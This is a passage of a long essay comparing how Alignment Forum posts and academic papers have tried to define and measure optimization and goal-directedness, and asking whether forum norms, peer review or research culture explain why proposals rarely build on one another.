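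Someone commenting on the 2008 post much later drew a distinction that helps with such cases, between power, which one can observe from a mind's effects without knowing how it works, and effort, which depends on the particular method of search. The commenter had just reread the post and realized that they had been "kinda thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years".

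## Has the same question accumulated better in academic papers?

Academic researchers have worked on a related question, usually called agency or goal-directedness. They ask how well the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 test for when to call something an optimizer, but it differs from asking how strongly a process pushed the world toward an outcome. Academic papers are a useful comparison with the forum posts because researchers normally have to explain how their papers relate to earlier work, and reviewers can insist on it.

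### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Legg is the researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky about the 2008 formula. The paper compares two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A device explanation is a table that lists a response to each situation. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action toward it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives:

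P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent explanations give to the observed actions, and M_device is the same average for the device explanations.

The paper tested this in a small grid world where the only possible goals were four coloured balloons. A device could react to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible tables assigning a move to each. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was judged a device, by odds of hundreds of millions to one, and one that went straight to a balloon was judged an agent, by about 940 to one. An object that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% chance of being a device, although neither explanation fitted it well.

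Whether an object is classified as an agent or a device depends heavily on which explanations are allowed. Another object set off toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but hundreds of trillions to one that it is an agent if agents may change goals.

A more general version would treat every possible program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. The agent explanation can then score better than the device explanation by at most a fixed margin, however long the observation lasts. The authors suggested also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, citing a paper Filan co-wrote. They cited no forum posts, although their calculation is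 a probabilistic version of Yudkowsky's test based on description length.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found two faults in this approach. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, which a goal can't shorten further. The calculation is also based only on what a system actually does, so it can count an accident as a purpose. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

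They therefore defined agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chooses and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

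The paper extends this experiment into an algorithm. The experimenter holds fixed everything in a causal model except two variables, changes one and checks whether the other responds. A decision is a variable whose rule responds to changes in its consequences, but stops responding when the experimenter cuts the variable off from those consequences. The authors proved that under five assumptions the algorithm identifies the decisions and the goals they serve. One assumption fails when a robot and a person share a goal, and the algorithm then treats them as a single agent.

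By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would follow the same rule if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. Likewise, a policy that stays fixed after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Filan had wanted to know whether a trained controller was itself optimizing, but this definition tends to count whatever produced the controller as the agent, rather than the controller itself.

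Kenton and colleagues also corrected earlier work by one of their co-authors, Tom Everitt. He and others had concluded that a recommender system would have no incentive to change people's opinions if it maximized the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues showed that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore the system's choices.

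Kumar had also co-written the study of Flint's definition in the Game of Life. *Discovering Agents* cites four Alignment Forum posts, including Flint's. It calls Flint's proposal insightful but faults it for not specifying which part of an optimizing system is the agent. The paper does not cite Yudkowsky's 2008 measure.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The algorithm requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules that govern the other variables. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) observed that one can draw the same mouse with or without these labels, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are present. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no result. They replaced it with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it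 pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For each achievable level of expected utility, MEG finds the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way to do that well. These policies predict behaviour at different levels of competence. MEG uses the prediction that best fits the observed behaviour, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

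In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and action, one number β identifies each of these policies. The measure is then:

MEG(π, u) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the policy under test, u is the utility function, and the sum is over all decisions. At each decision, a is the action taken in state s and n is the number of available actions. The prediction π_β gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher value. When β is zero, it is uniform. When β is very large, it puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and when β is negative, it gives more probability to actions with lower value. The paper uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

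Suppose a mouse can go toward the cheese, with utility 1, or away from it, with utility −1, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The prediction gives going toward the cheese a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform prediction gets log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

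The authors proved four main properties:

- Shifting or rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, even if the rescaling reverses its sign.
- The score lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only best one gets the maximum.
- A system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect.
- If decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, allowing any utility function over each. A system that steers next week's events must also appear to steer tomorrow's.

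Because of the first property, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The authors mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The property also fixes a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour and supplied most of the mathematics. The usual method in that field rates a mouse that always finds the cheese as more goal-directed when the utilities are doubled.

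### The experiments with the measure

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right without falling off the cliff that runs along the top row. Thirty per cent of the time, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would. They computed one score for the reward the environment gives, and another for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour, which they found using a neural network.

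The first experiment used policies that choose the best action except on a fraction of moves, which are random. When that fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats to 0.20, and the score for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

In the second, they used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explained the decline by saying that success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well, but the rise at the end doesn't fit this trend. The scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were rewarded. With a single goal square, the network's score was 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so its search probably missed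 a better-fitting function.

Hanson's worry from 2008, that any behaviour optimizes something, also applies to this measure. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions. The authors avoid this by restricting the utility function to other variables, such as the agent's position. For the same reason, they said, scoring a language model by the text it produces would not be very insightful.

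### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with ability. Everitt also co-wrote the MEG paper. The formula for MEG supports the objection. In a Markov decision process, the expected log-probability equals βE_π(u) minus a term that does not depend on π. For a given task and utility function, two policies with the same expected utility therefore get the same score.

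The 2025 paper asks how much of its ability a system uses:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose random choices build a tower 14 cm high on average, and a model using its full ability would build one 18 cm high. If the model actually builds one 17 cm high, it scores 0.75, while a weak model that uses its full ability scores 1.

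The paper estimates a model's full ability by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. The paper first tests the model only on estimating a block's height, then uses its recorded errors to simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured equally well during the full task.

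They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

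Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubted that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagined a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MEG gives every such mouse a score of 0. They argued that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

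Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given only a network's weights could not identify which task it had learned. That experiment is weaker evidence, since other classifiers might have succeeded.

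Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated text mazes. In the smallest mazes, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but a useless key did. When two routes were equally short and one had the key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

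They then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, with about 70% accuracy. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves in the reconstructed maze. The authors took this as a sign that many of its failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But some of those matches must be due to chance, because two of the four directions often lead closer to a goal. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstruction did. Altering the internal activity at single layers did not change the model's behavior, so the authors left open whether the reconstructed map causes its choices.

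### How the papers compare with the forum posts

The table uses the four levels of engagement applied earlier to the forum proposals. It starts with the second paper, and its last column covers forum posts about agents, goals or optimization.

| Paper | Use | Comparison | Mention | Forum posts cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | – | – | Four, including Flint's |
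| MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | – | None |
| Everitt and colleagues | – | MacDermott and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues | Two, on goal-directedness |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | None |
| Arghal and colleagues | – | MacDermott and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard | – | One, on instrumental goals |

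Three of the five papers use an earlier one, which is no better than the forum's ten of fourteen. But the papers keep up with recent work much better. Each uses the paper just before it or compares itself with it, while most forum proposals go back to Yudkowsky or Flint and skip the work in between. Six papers are a small sample, though, and papers chosen because they address the same problem are likely to look well connected.

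The papers do not share a measure either. None of the three that followed MEG computed it for a language model, and the two that tested language models each used its own method. Later papers have reused earlier objections and distinctions more consistently than they have reused earlier measures.

The papers also overlap with forum work that they don't cite. For a policy that does better than random, MEG equals the smallest divergence from random behaviour needed to do as well. This is Garrabrant's measure with the divergence reversed, a variant that MacDermott's 2023 forum posts allowed for. The 2025 formula has the same form as the 2023 theorem, a gain in expected utility multiplied by a scale factor, but the 2025 scale factor also depends on the system's ability.

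Peer review may explain some of the continuity among the papers, but they had other advantages. Everitt co-wrote the 2022, 2024 and 2025 papers, and MacDermott co-wrote those of 2022 and 2024. DeepMind employed at least one author of each of the first four papers, so some of this was paid work. The 2022 and 2024 papers also share a mathematical framework, causal influence diagrams, which mark the variables in a causal model that are decisions or utilities. Both definitions could therefore be applied to the same mouse example to see exactly where they differed.

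The timing also suggests that review was not the only cause. The August 2022 preprint of *Discovering Agents* already contained its criticisms of Orseau and colleagues and of Flint, before the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The journal's reviewers probably didn't have to ask for them, although the authors may have written them with reviewers in mind. MacDermott's forum posts had compared rival measures just as carefully without any reviewers.

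Nobody took up the theorem posted in 2023, but Rajcic and Søgaard published a detailed critique of MEG within a year of the 2024 paper. Neither of them had co-written the earlier papers, so shared authorship can't explain the critique. They may have found MEG because it appeared at a major conference, or because many more researchers were by then interested in the goals of language models. There are too few papers here to tell which.

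## Do forum norms and rewards explain the record?

The people who built the Alignment Forum chose an online forum over academic peer review. They opened a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, a neighbouring discussion site. In their launch announcement, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but that with the internet, a forum looked more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They hoped this would help the field form good standards and methods.

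The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, describes "distributed rating of quality" as the forum's version of peer review, which in practice means readers vote on posts and comments. By then, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, and the developers hoped the site would become the field's archive and library.

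The posts on optimization support the claim about speed. Readers in 2008 found most of the weak points in Yudkowsky's measure within weeks, and Chantiel got a link to Flint's definition within an hour. How thoroughly readers examine posts has varied much more. Bostock's four posts on defining optimization went four years without a comment. Careful readers of the 2023 theorem by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel caught only small mistakes and missed the contradiction among its requirements. Votes help even less, because readers can't tell from a high score whether a post repeats an earlier one.

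### Why the forum might favour new proposals

The fullest complaint about the forum's norms is in a comment under a call on LessWrong for reviews of alignment posts from 2021. The commenter thought LessWrong was probably a worse system for AI safety research than academic publishing. The commenter wrote that a paper with only a couple of references would be unthinkable in physics or computer science, but that such posts are normal on the forums, even when they propose new theories. Someone who works on the Alignment Forum replied that things weren't working well there, but had different criticisms.

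The commenter gave no data, but the posts on optimization provide some. Eight of the fourteen attempts compared earlier leave out a notable predecessor, and *A universal score for optimizers* had less research behind it than its author wished. A required survey of earlier work would probably have filled many of these gaps, but it is less clear that anyone would have made more use of that work. DragonGod, for example, discussed Armstrong's objections but left the main one unanswered. The academic papers on goal-directedness also overlap with forum posts they don't cite, so a norm of surveying the literature helps only with work that authors and reviewers know about.

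Voting might also favour new proposals. The same commenter said that people read most posts within a few days of publication, and that many upvote before reading past the title. Academic papers, by contrast, collect citations over years. If the commenter is right, a short, self-contained definition has an advantage over a repair to a three-year-old theorem, because fewer voters know enough to judge the repair. That inference is a conjecture, which could be tested by comparing the votes for new definitions with the votes for posts that extend old ones.

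The nearest thing to data on what readers wanted is a survey of 34 people the developers had invited to the test version. They rated how often they would like to see each of eight kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical research scored highest, averaging 4.4. Clearer explanations and summaries of earlier research came fourth with 3.7, between once every month or two (3) and once every week or two (4), so respondents wanted these fairly often too. An extension of an old theorem could have counted as new theory, so the survey shows at most a mild preference for new research over exposition.

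A researcher commenting on *the case for a journal of ai alignment*, an earlier proposal, said they often stayed off the forum for months to avoid distraction, and then had little motivation to comment on a post that was already two months old. Authors may lose useful comments this way. But later writers do go back to a few old posts, such as Flint's, which has nearly sixty links to it. Early votes might decide which posts last, or Flint's post might have lasted because people found it useful.

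The lack of referees is better documented. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that work on the forum rarely gets feedback as deep as peer review, and that most knowledgeable review happens in private documents. Shah, who had used Flint's definition to rebuild arguments about AI risk, reported under the call for reviews usually giving feedback on papers, in private. Shah said that making it public might take ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to people with very different backgrounds and because Shah would hold it to a higher standard.

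This helps explain why some expert criticism never enters the public record. It's still a conjecture that referees would have made later work build more on earlier work. A physicist with a few peer-reviewed papers, commenting on the journal proposal, recalled only one useful remark from a reviewer, who had spotted a typo in an equation. Yudkowsky's readers found the problems with his measure without being paid. But nobody on the forum had the job of checking whether the next proposal dealt with those problems.

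Unfinished work is another possible cause, because it may be hard to build on. The forum launched with an invitation to post any thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a lab colleague, so nobody has to finish a project before posting about it. Altair posted his drafts in 2023 because he had already spent too long on them, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel posted their theorem as they were stopping work. But the freedom to post drafts probably helped in Altair's case, since *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* and Dovetail's wiki both use his drafts, which he might never have published if the forum accepted only finished work.

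These conditions also applied to Filan, Flint, and Krakovna and Kumar, whose posts did build on one another. The forum's norms allowed authors to skip earlier work, but they can't explain why only some did.

### The debate over reviewing posts from 2021

LessWrong already had a form of delayed review, in which users look back at an earlier year's posts, write reviews and vote. The call for reviews suggested using it as a test bed for more review in AI alignment, which its writer had heard many researchers wish for. The writer had hesitated to set up anything official because the field was "quite preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet agree on its basic concepts and methods, which made it hard to create shared standards of quality. The writer also lacked the time to maintain a new institution. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

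The call named Shah among those who had wanted more review. Shah replied that much alignment work was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but that reviewers could fix this only if they were better at judging such work than its authors, which seemed unlikely. Shah also expected reviewers to return to old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing and to say little about its details, although comments on details are usually the useful part of a review.

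One reader suggested that each review have a section on the work's importance and another on its details, and observed that forum discussions covered importance at length but said little about details. Shah answered that academic reviewers usually deal with importance quickly, by confirming that a paper addresses a problem the field already considers important and doesn't just repeat what people have said before. *A universal score for optimizers* needed a check for repetition before publication. But reviewers can check importance quickly only because their field has already agreed on which problems matter.

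Another reader objected that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah agreed that the original comment had overstated the point, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems.

The longest reply argued that a single thoughtful review can clarify a single post, so people need not wait for everyone to join in, and reviewing could grow a little each year. If the top-voted posts were controversial, readers could at least learn this from published reviews. Shah thought people already knew that most alignment work was controversial outside the author's own school. Another suggestion was that detailed reviews may be most useful soon after a post appears, while judgments of its importance may be better two years later. LessWrong's annual review comes too late for those early, detailed reviews.

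The reviews of posts on optimization give both sides some support. Filan's review of his own post about bottle caps noted that the problem was still open. The review took no special expertise to write, and it would be useful to anyone deciding what to work on. The critical review of Flint's post found details that Flint had missed, but its larger complaint, about the choice of concept, was closer to what Shah had predicted. Neither review has led to a new version of either author's work.

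Wentworth's post on description length and Krakovna and Kumar's study of the Game of Life both date from 2021, so they were old enough for the review Shah and the others were discussing. Neither was among the five leading posts a commenter listed.

Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed posts outside the annual schedule in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, to get a better idea of what peer review in AI alignment might look like. In the discussion of *the case for a journal of ai alignment*, its author proposed that people earn a token by writing a review and spend it to have one of their own posts reviewed. Newcomers could earn their first token by writing a clear explanation of existing work. This would have directly rewarded people for reading and explaining earlier proposals, which is otherwise rewarded through votes.

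### Paid reviews at the ILIAD conference

A commenter on the journal proposal thought it was too early to start a journal, since a new one would have little prestige. Machine learning conferences were becoming more open to safety research, although theoretical work was still very hard to publish there. The commenter suggested revisiting the idea in a year and a half to three years. Under the later call for reviews, someone else recalled several ideas for journals and conferences that had come to nothing, mostly because the people who had them were busy.

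*Proceedings of ILIAD* is a progress report by the organisers of ILIAD, an AI alignment research conference first held in 2024 with about 120 participants. It lists academics' complaints about alignment researchers, including that they reinvent the wheel and neglect earlier literature. The organisers saw a lot of truth in many such criticisms. They also thought that academic venues served abstract, long-term research badly, and wanted to combine the speed of a forum with the attention of a good referee.

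Their first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned two submissions at random to each author who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, which accompanied a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, they offered reviewers money:

- $200 for a useful review;
- $400 for an excellent one;
- another $100 for the reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of an accepted paper for people deciding whether to read it.

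Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at $300 each and one reviewer abstract, or about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers rarely quarrelled over the abstracts, though the organisers had worried they would. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slower. When the Alignment Journal, a successor project, described the experiment in 2026, the organisers had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants. They also found it hard to separate the effect of the promised money from that of the conference deadline.

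The organisers' views on what was worth publishing may matter more for definitions than the payments do. When a reader asked whether the proceedings would consider a taxonomy of what different fields mean by "agent", the organisers answered that they would "love to see" a paper that collected and compared definitions from the academic literature and the Alignment Forum. They said they were asking whether at least a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than what already existed, not whether it was novel enough to deserve publication. Among the attempts to define optimization, only MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's posts come close to collecting and comparing definitions in this way.

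### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal's founders criticized the forum's feedback as "extremely uneven and illegible". In their view, only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review, and the reviewers usually get no reward because academic institutions treat such reviews as informal. Krakovna, one of the journal's advisers, and Daniel Murfet, a senior editor, have both worked on this question. Murfet wrote the thermodynamic post that links to Yudkowsky's measure.

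The founders plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible schedule starts with $100 plus $20 for every page outside the appendices, and doubles this for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review that arrives a week early would earn $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract.

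The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. They warned that reviewers might dispute an editor's judgment of their work, that editors might favour their friends, and that many government employees couldn't accept the money. If payments do harm, the founders say they may abandon them.

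Reviewer abstracts address repetition more directly. They are supposed to cover a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work. The reviewer writes the text, and authors who can't get it changed can only accept it or withdraw the paper. On the forum, a comment may supply the same information, but only if someone writes one and readers see it.

The Alignment Journal covers agent foundations and welcomes negative results, such as counterexamples, refutations of published results and "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason". Papers don't have to be strictly new, and the journal will publish synthesis if it is correct and advances understanding. Its editors will reject surveys "without deep synthesis" before review, so a survey of definitions of optimization would have to work out how they are related.

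The editors of *The Alignment Journal* at first invited only selected authors. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that submissions were open. That day, its homepage listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. One manuscript extends an earlier theorem, which held that anyone who can query a sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent can approximately reconstruct its environment. The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything relevant. The new version drops both assumptions and also covers less general agents.

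Another manuscript reviews 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. A third gives conditions under which an AI with imperfect values would cause a catastrophe as its optimizing power grows without limit. None of the four tries to define optimization. The first two are the kind of work that is scarce in the optimization record, but their authors might have written them without the journal.

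### What reviewers could have changed

Reviewers would have made the most difference where a post repeated an earlier proposal. A reviewer who knew Yudkowsky's formula could have pointed it out before *A universal score for optimizers* was published. The post could then have been shorter and covered only its one new idea, a way to estimate the scores of strong players. A reviewer could also have asked MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel to compare their measures with Flint's definition.

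*Optimisation Measures* might have gained the most from the journal's review. The journal requires correct proofs, so a reviewer would have had reason to look for the problem with constant utility functions and the gap in the argument about losses, both of which are easy to repair. The main result also fits the journal's description of a failed formalization, since the theorem shows why the six formal requirements lead back to expected utility. A corrected version, with a reviewer's account of what it had ruled out, would have been easier for others to build on, though whether anyone would have done so is a guess.

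The journal would not have covered much of the record. With few exceptions, authors must post a manuscript on a standard preprint server before they submit it. Most of the attempts to define optimization are forum posts, drafts or wiki pages, so someone would first have to turn them into papers. AlexMennen's objection and Shah's work with Flint's definition are comments, which could enter the journal only through a paper that brought the scattered arguments together.

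AI may soon make reviewers less scarce. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews of journal articles were better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely. Its founders have also considered giving reviewers a report from a specialized AI service, which takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50 per paper. Forum writers could get such a report without a journal. A report might have pointed the 2018 author to Yudkowsky's formula, but Altair didn't need one to find Flint's work, which he already knew when he left it out of his drafts.

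Reviews seem less likely to lead people to build on a proposal. One commenter on *the case for a journal of ai alignment* thought the most valuable feedback was a suggestion to combine one person's idea with another's. In their experience, such suggestions come more often from private documents and forum comments than from formal review, which is mainly quality control. The payments go to reviewers, while someone who continues an abandoned project gets at most a publication. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel already had attentive readers when they stopped, but they had come to doubt that a definition of optimization was worth pursuing without a clear use for it.

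## Does the way these researchers choose and judge problems explain it?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel said in 2023 that they had been looking for a "true name" for optimization. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) had explained the phrase as a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even when someone optimizes for it very hard. Most formulations are only proxies, which fail under that pressure. In Wentworth's story, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. He expected a powerful AI trained on human ratings to exploit the ratings in the same way.

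His example of a formulation that does hold up is mutual information. Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and they make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals. If a signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone listening can tell whether the signal was 0. Mutual information counts the bits that one variable reveals about another:

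I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) )

Here it is 0.92 bits. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, in which case no adversary can learn anything from the leak.

A reader objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm. If a proxy never differs from true utility by more than ε, choosing the option with the best proxy value loses at most 2ε of true utility. The dangerous proxies are accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in the unusual ones that optimization leads to.

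Wentworth wrote that if researchers had true names for optimizers and goals, they could inspect a trained system for an inner optimizer with an unintended goal. Filan had wanted something similar in 2018. One sign of a true name, according to Wentworth, is that people should be able to extract the same one from many different instances of the concept. The "acid test" is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever fits the formulation also has the other properties people expect.

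### Why this favours a fresh start

Researchers often judge a definition early, by whether it makes them less confused. Altair said in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that he hadn't needed expected utility "for deconfusing myself about optimization". That is a sensible way for him to decide what to think about next. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to know how to give credit for the size of a gain, and Altair's orderings didn't help them with that.

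The search for a true name also makes a near miss look less valuable. The engineers could add a second statistical condition to zero correlation, and then a third, and an adversary might still find a statistic they had left out. A researcher who thinks this way has little reason to repair a measure that fails on a few cases, since the failures suggest that the whole approach is wrong. *Robust Constraint*, for instance, abandons Flint's definition as soon as it turns out to cover a rolling ball.

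Researchers who use this method can still build on one another's work. Filan's bottle cap also began as an intuition, but he published it as a case that definitions should handle, so Flint and Dovetail could both work on it. If he had only reported that existing definitions confused him, they would have had much less to respond to.

### The case for working independently

*We are confused about agency* (2026) criticizes this research culture, with which its author is deeply engaged. It describes the title phrase as a membership signal among agent foundations researchers, who usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematics is done. It argues that if "we" means everyone, the claim takes a lot of scholarship to support, because statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all contain relevant work. The paper also criticizes a loner attitude that values cleverness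 over scholarship and underestimates the slow, cumulative progress of academia, a point it credits to Murfet. It recommends working on specific confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

One commenter agreed that people on LessWrong tend to dismiss academia, but still thought working things out for oneself could be very useful, though slower. The commenter, who had searched several fields for help and found little, said that academics sometimes miss important questions or discuss them where nobody can find the discussion, and that many are uncomfortable with speculative topics.

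Rederiving an idea mostly benefits the person who does it. *A universal score for optimizers* reinvents Yudkowsky's formula, and its author may well have understood the formula better as a result, but readers gained little from the repetition.

Another commenter thought that researchers do have a paradigm, expected utility maximization, and that this inherited framework is the problem, because it has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one could be found. The commenter compared them to physicists before Einstein, who had equations for space and time that gave accurate predictions but would have been wrong to think that only details remained. The post's author answered that Einstein had started from a specific anomaly, the constant speed of light, and that AI safety is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon. Someone else replied that, if so, the field had got about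 as far as the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns.

The work on optimization gives some support to the worry about inherited frameworks, since MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stated their requirements in terms of expected utility and arrived back at it. But they discovered this by working carefully inside the framework, and would not have learned where it led if they had started afresh.

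Independent attempts can also confirm one another. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) gives the example of computability, which one can define with Turing machines, a kind of idealized computer, or with the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. Mathematicians compared the two definitions and proved that they cover exactly the same functions. DragonGod and Altair both came to measure optimization by the difference between two states' scores, but both started from Yudkowsky's formula, so their agreement is little evidence that the formula is right.

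The last argument is that a young field needs many attempts, most of which will fail. In a 2019 comment on Leong's *Agent Meta-Foundations and the Rocket Alignment Problem*, Vladimir Nesov observed that people can "doodle in math" before they have an established setting to work in, and that physicists and economists often do. In *Bunk in AF*, part of the 2026 series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 imagines two readers who agree that the field contains a lot of bunk. Bob thinks this discredits the field, while Alice thinks failed attempts are almost inevitable so early on and takes them as a sign that people are trying. Counting failed definitions of optimization won't settle who is right; it would be more informative to know whether anyone learned from them.

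### Shimi's argument from chemistry

Adam Shimi, one of the three people who had reviewed posts for the Alignment Forum, made a more detailed case for variety in *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* (2022). Shimi distinguished four levels at which researchers can pursue several options at once: the methods one person uses, the approaches to a fixed version of a problem, the ways of making the problem concrete, and the problem itself. Definitions of optimization belong to the third level, whose options Shimi called operationalizations. Researchers tend to absorb an operationalization so completely that they stop noticing its assumptions, which is a reason to keep more than one.

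The main example comes from the historian of science Hasok Chang. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. The measurements fit both formulas, so chemists could not work out the formula without the atomic weights, or the weights without the formula.

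Different groups of chemists got around this by relying on different evidence, such as weights, the volumes of gases, the parts of a compound that could replace one another, or the parts that an electric current separated. Each system worked well for some substances and helped chemists find facts that would have been hard to find with the others. By the 1860s chemists had combined several of these systems, using the idea of valency (the number of bonds an atom can form), and agreed on formulas close to those used today.

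Shimi did not think variety always helps. Linguists, for example, have reconstructed much of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with a single method. Keeping several operationalizations is worthwhile when more than one of them is reasonably productive. Working on several different problems is riskier, because people drift toward the easy ones.

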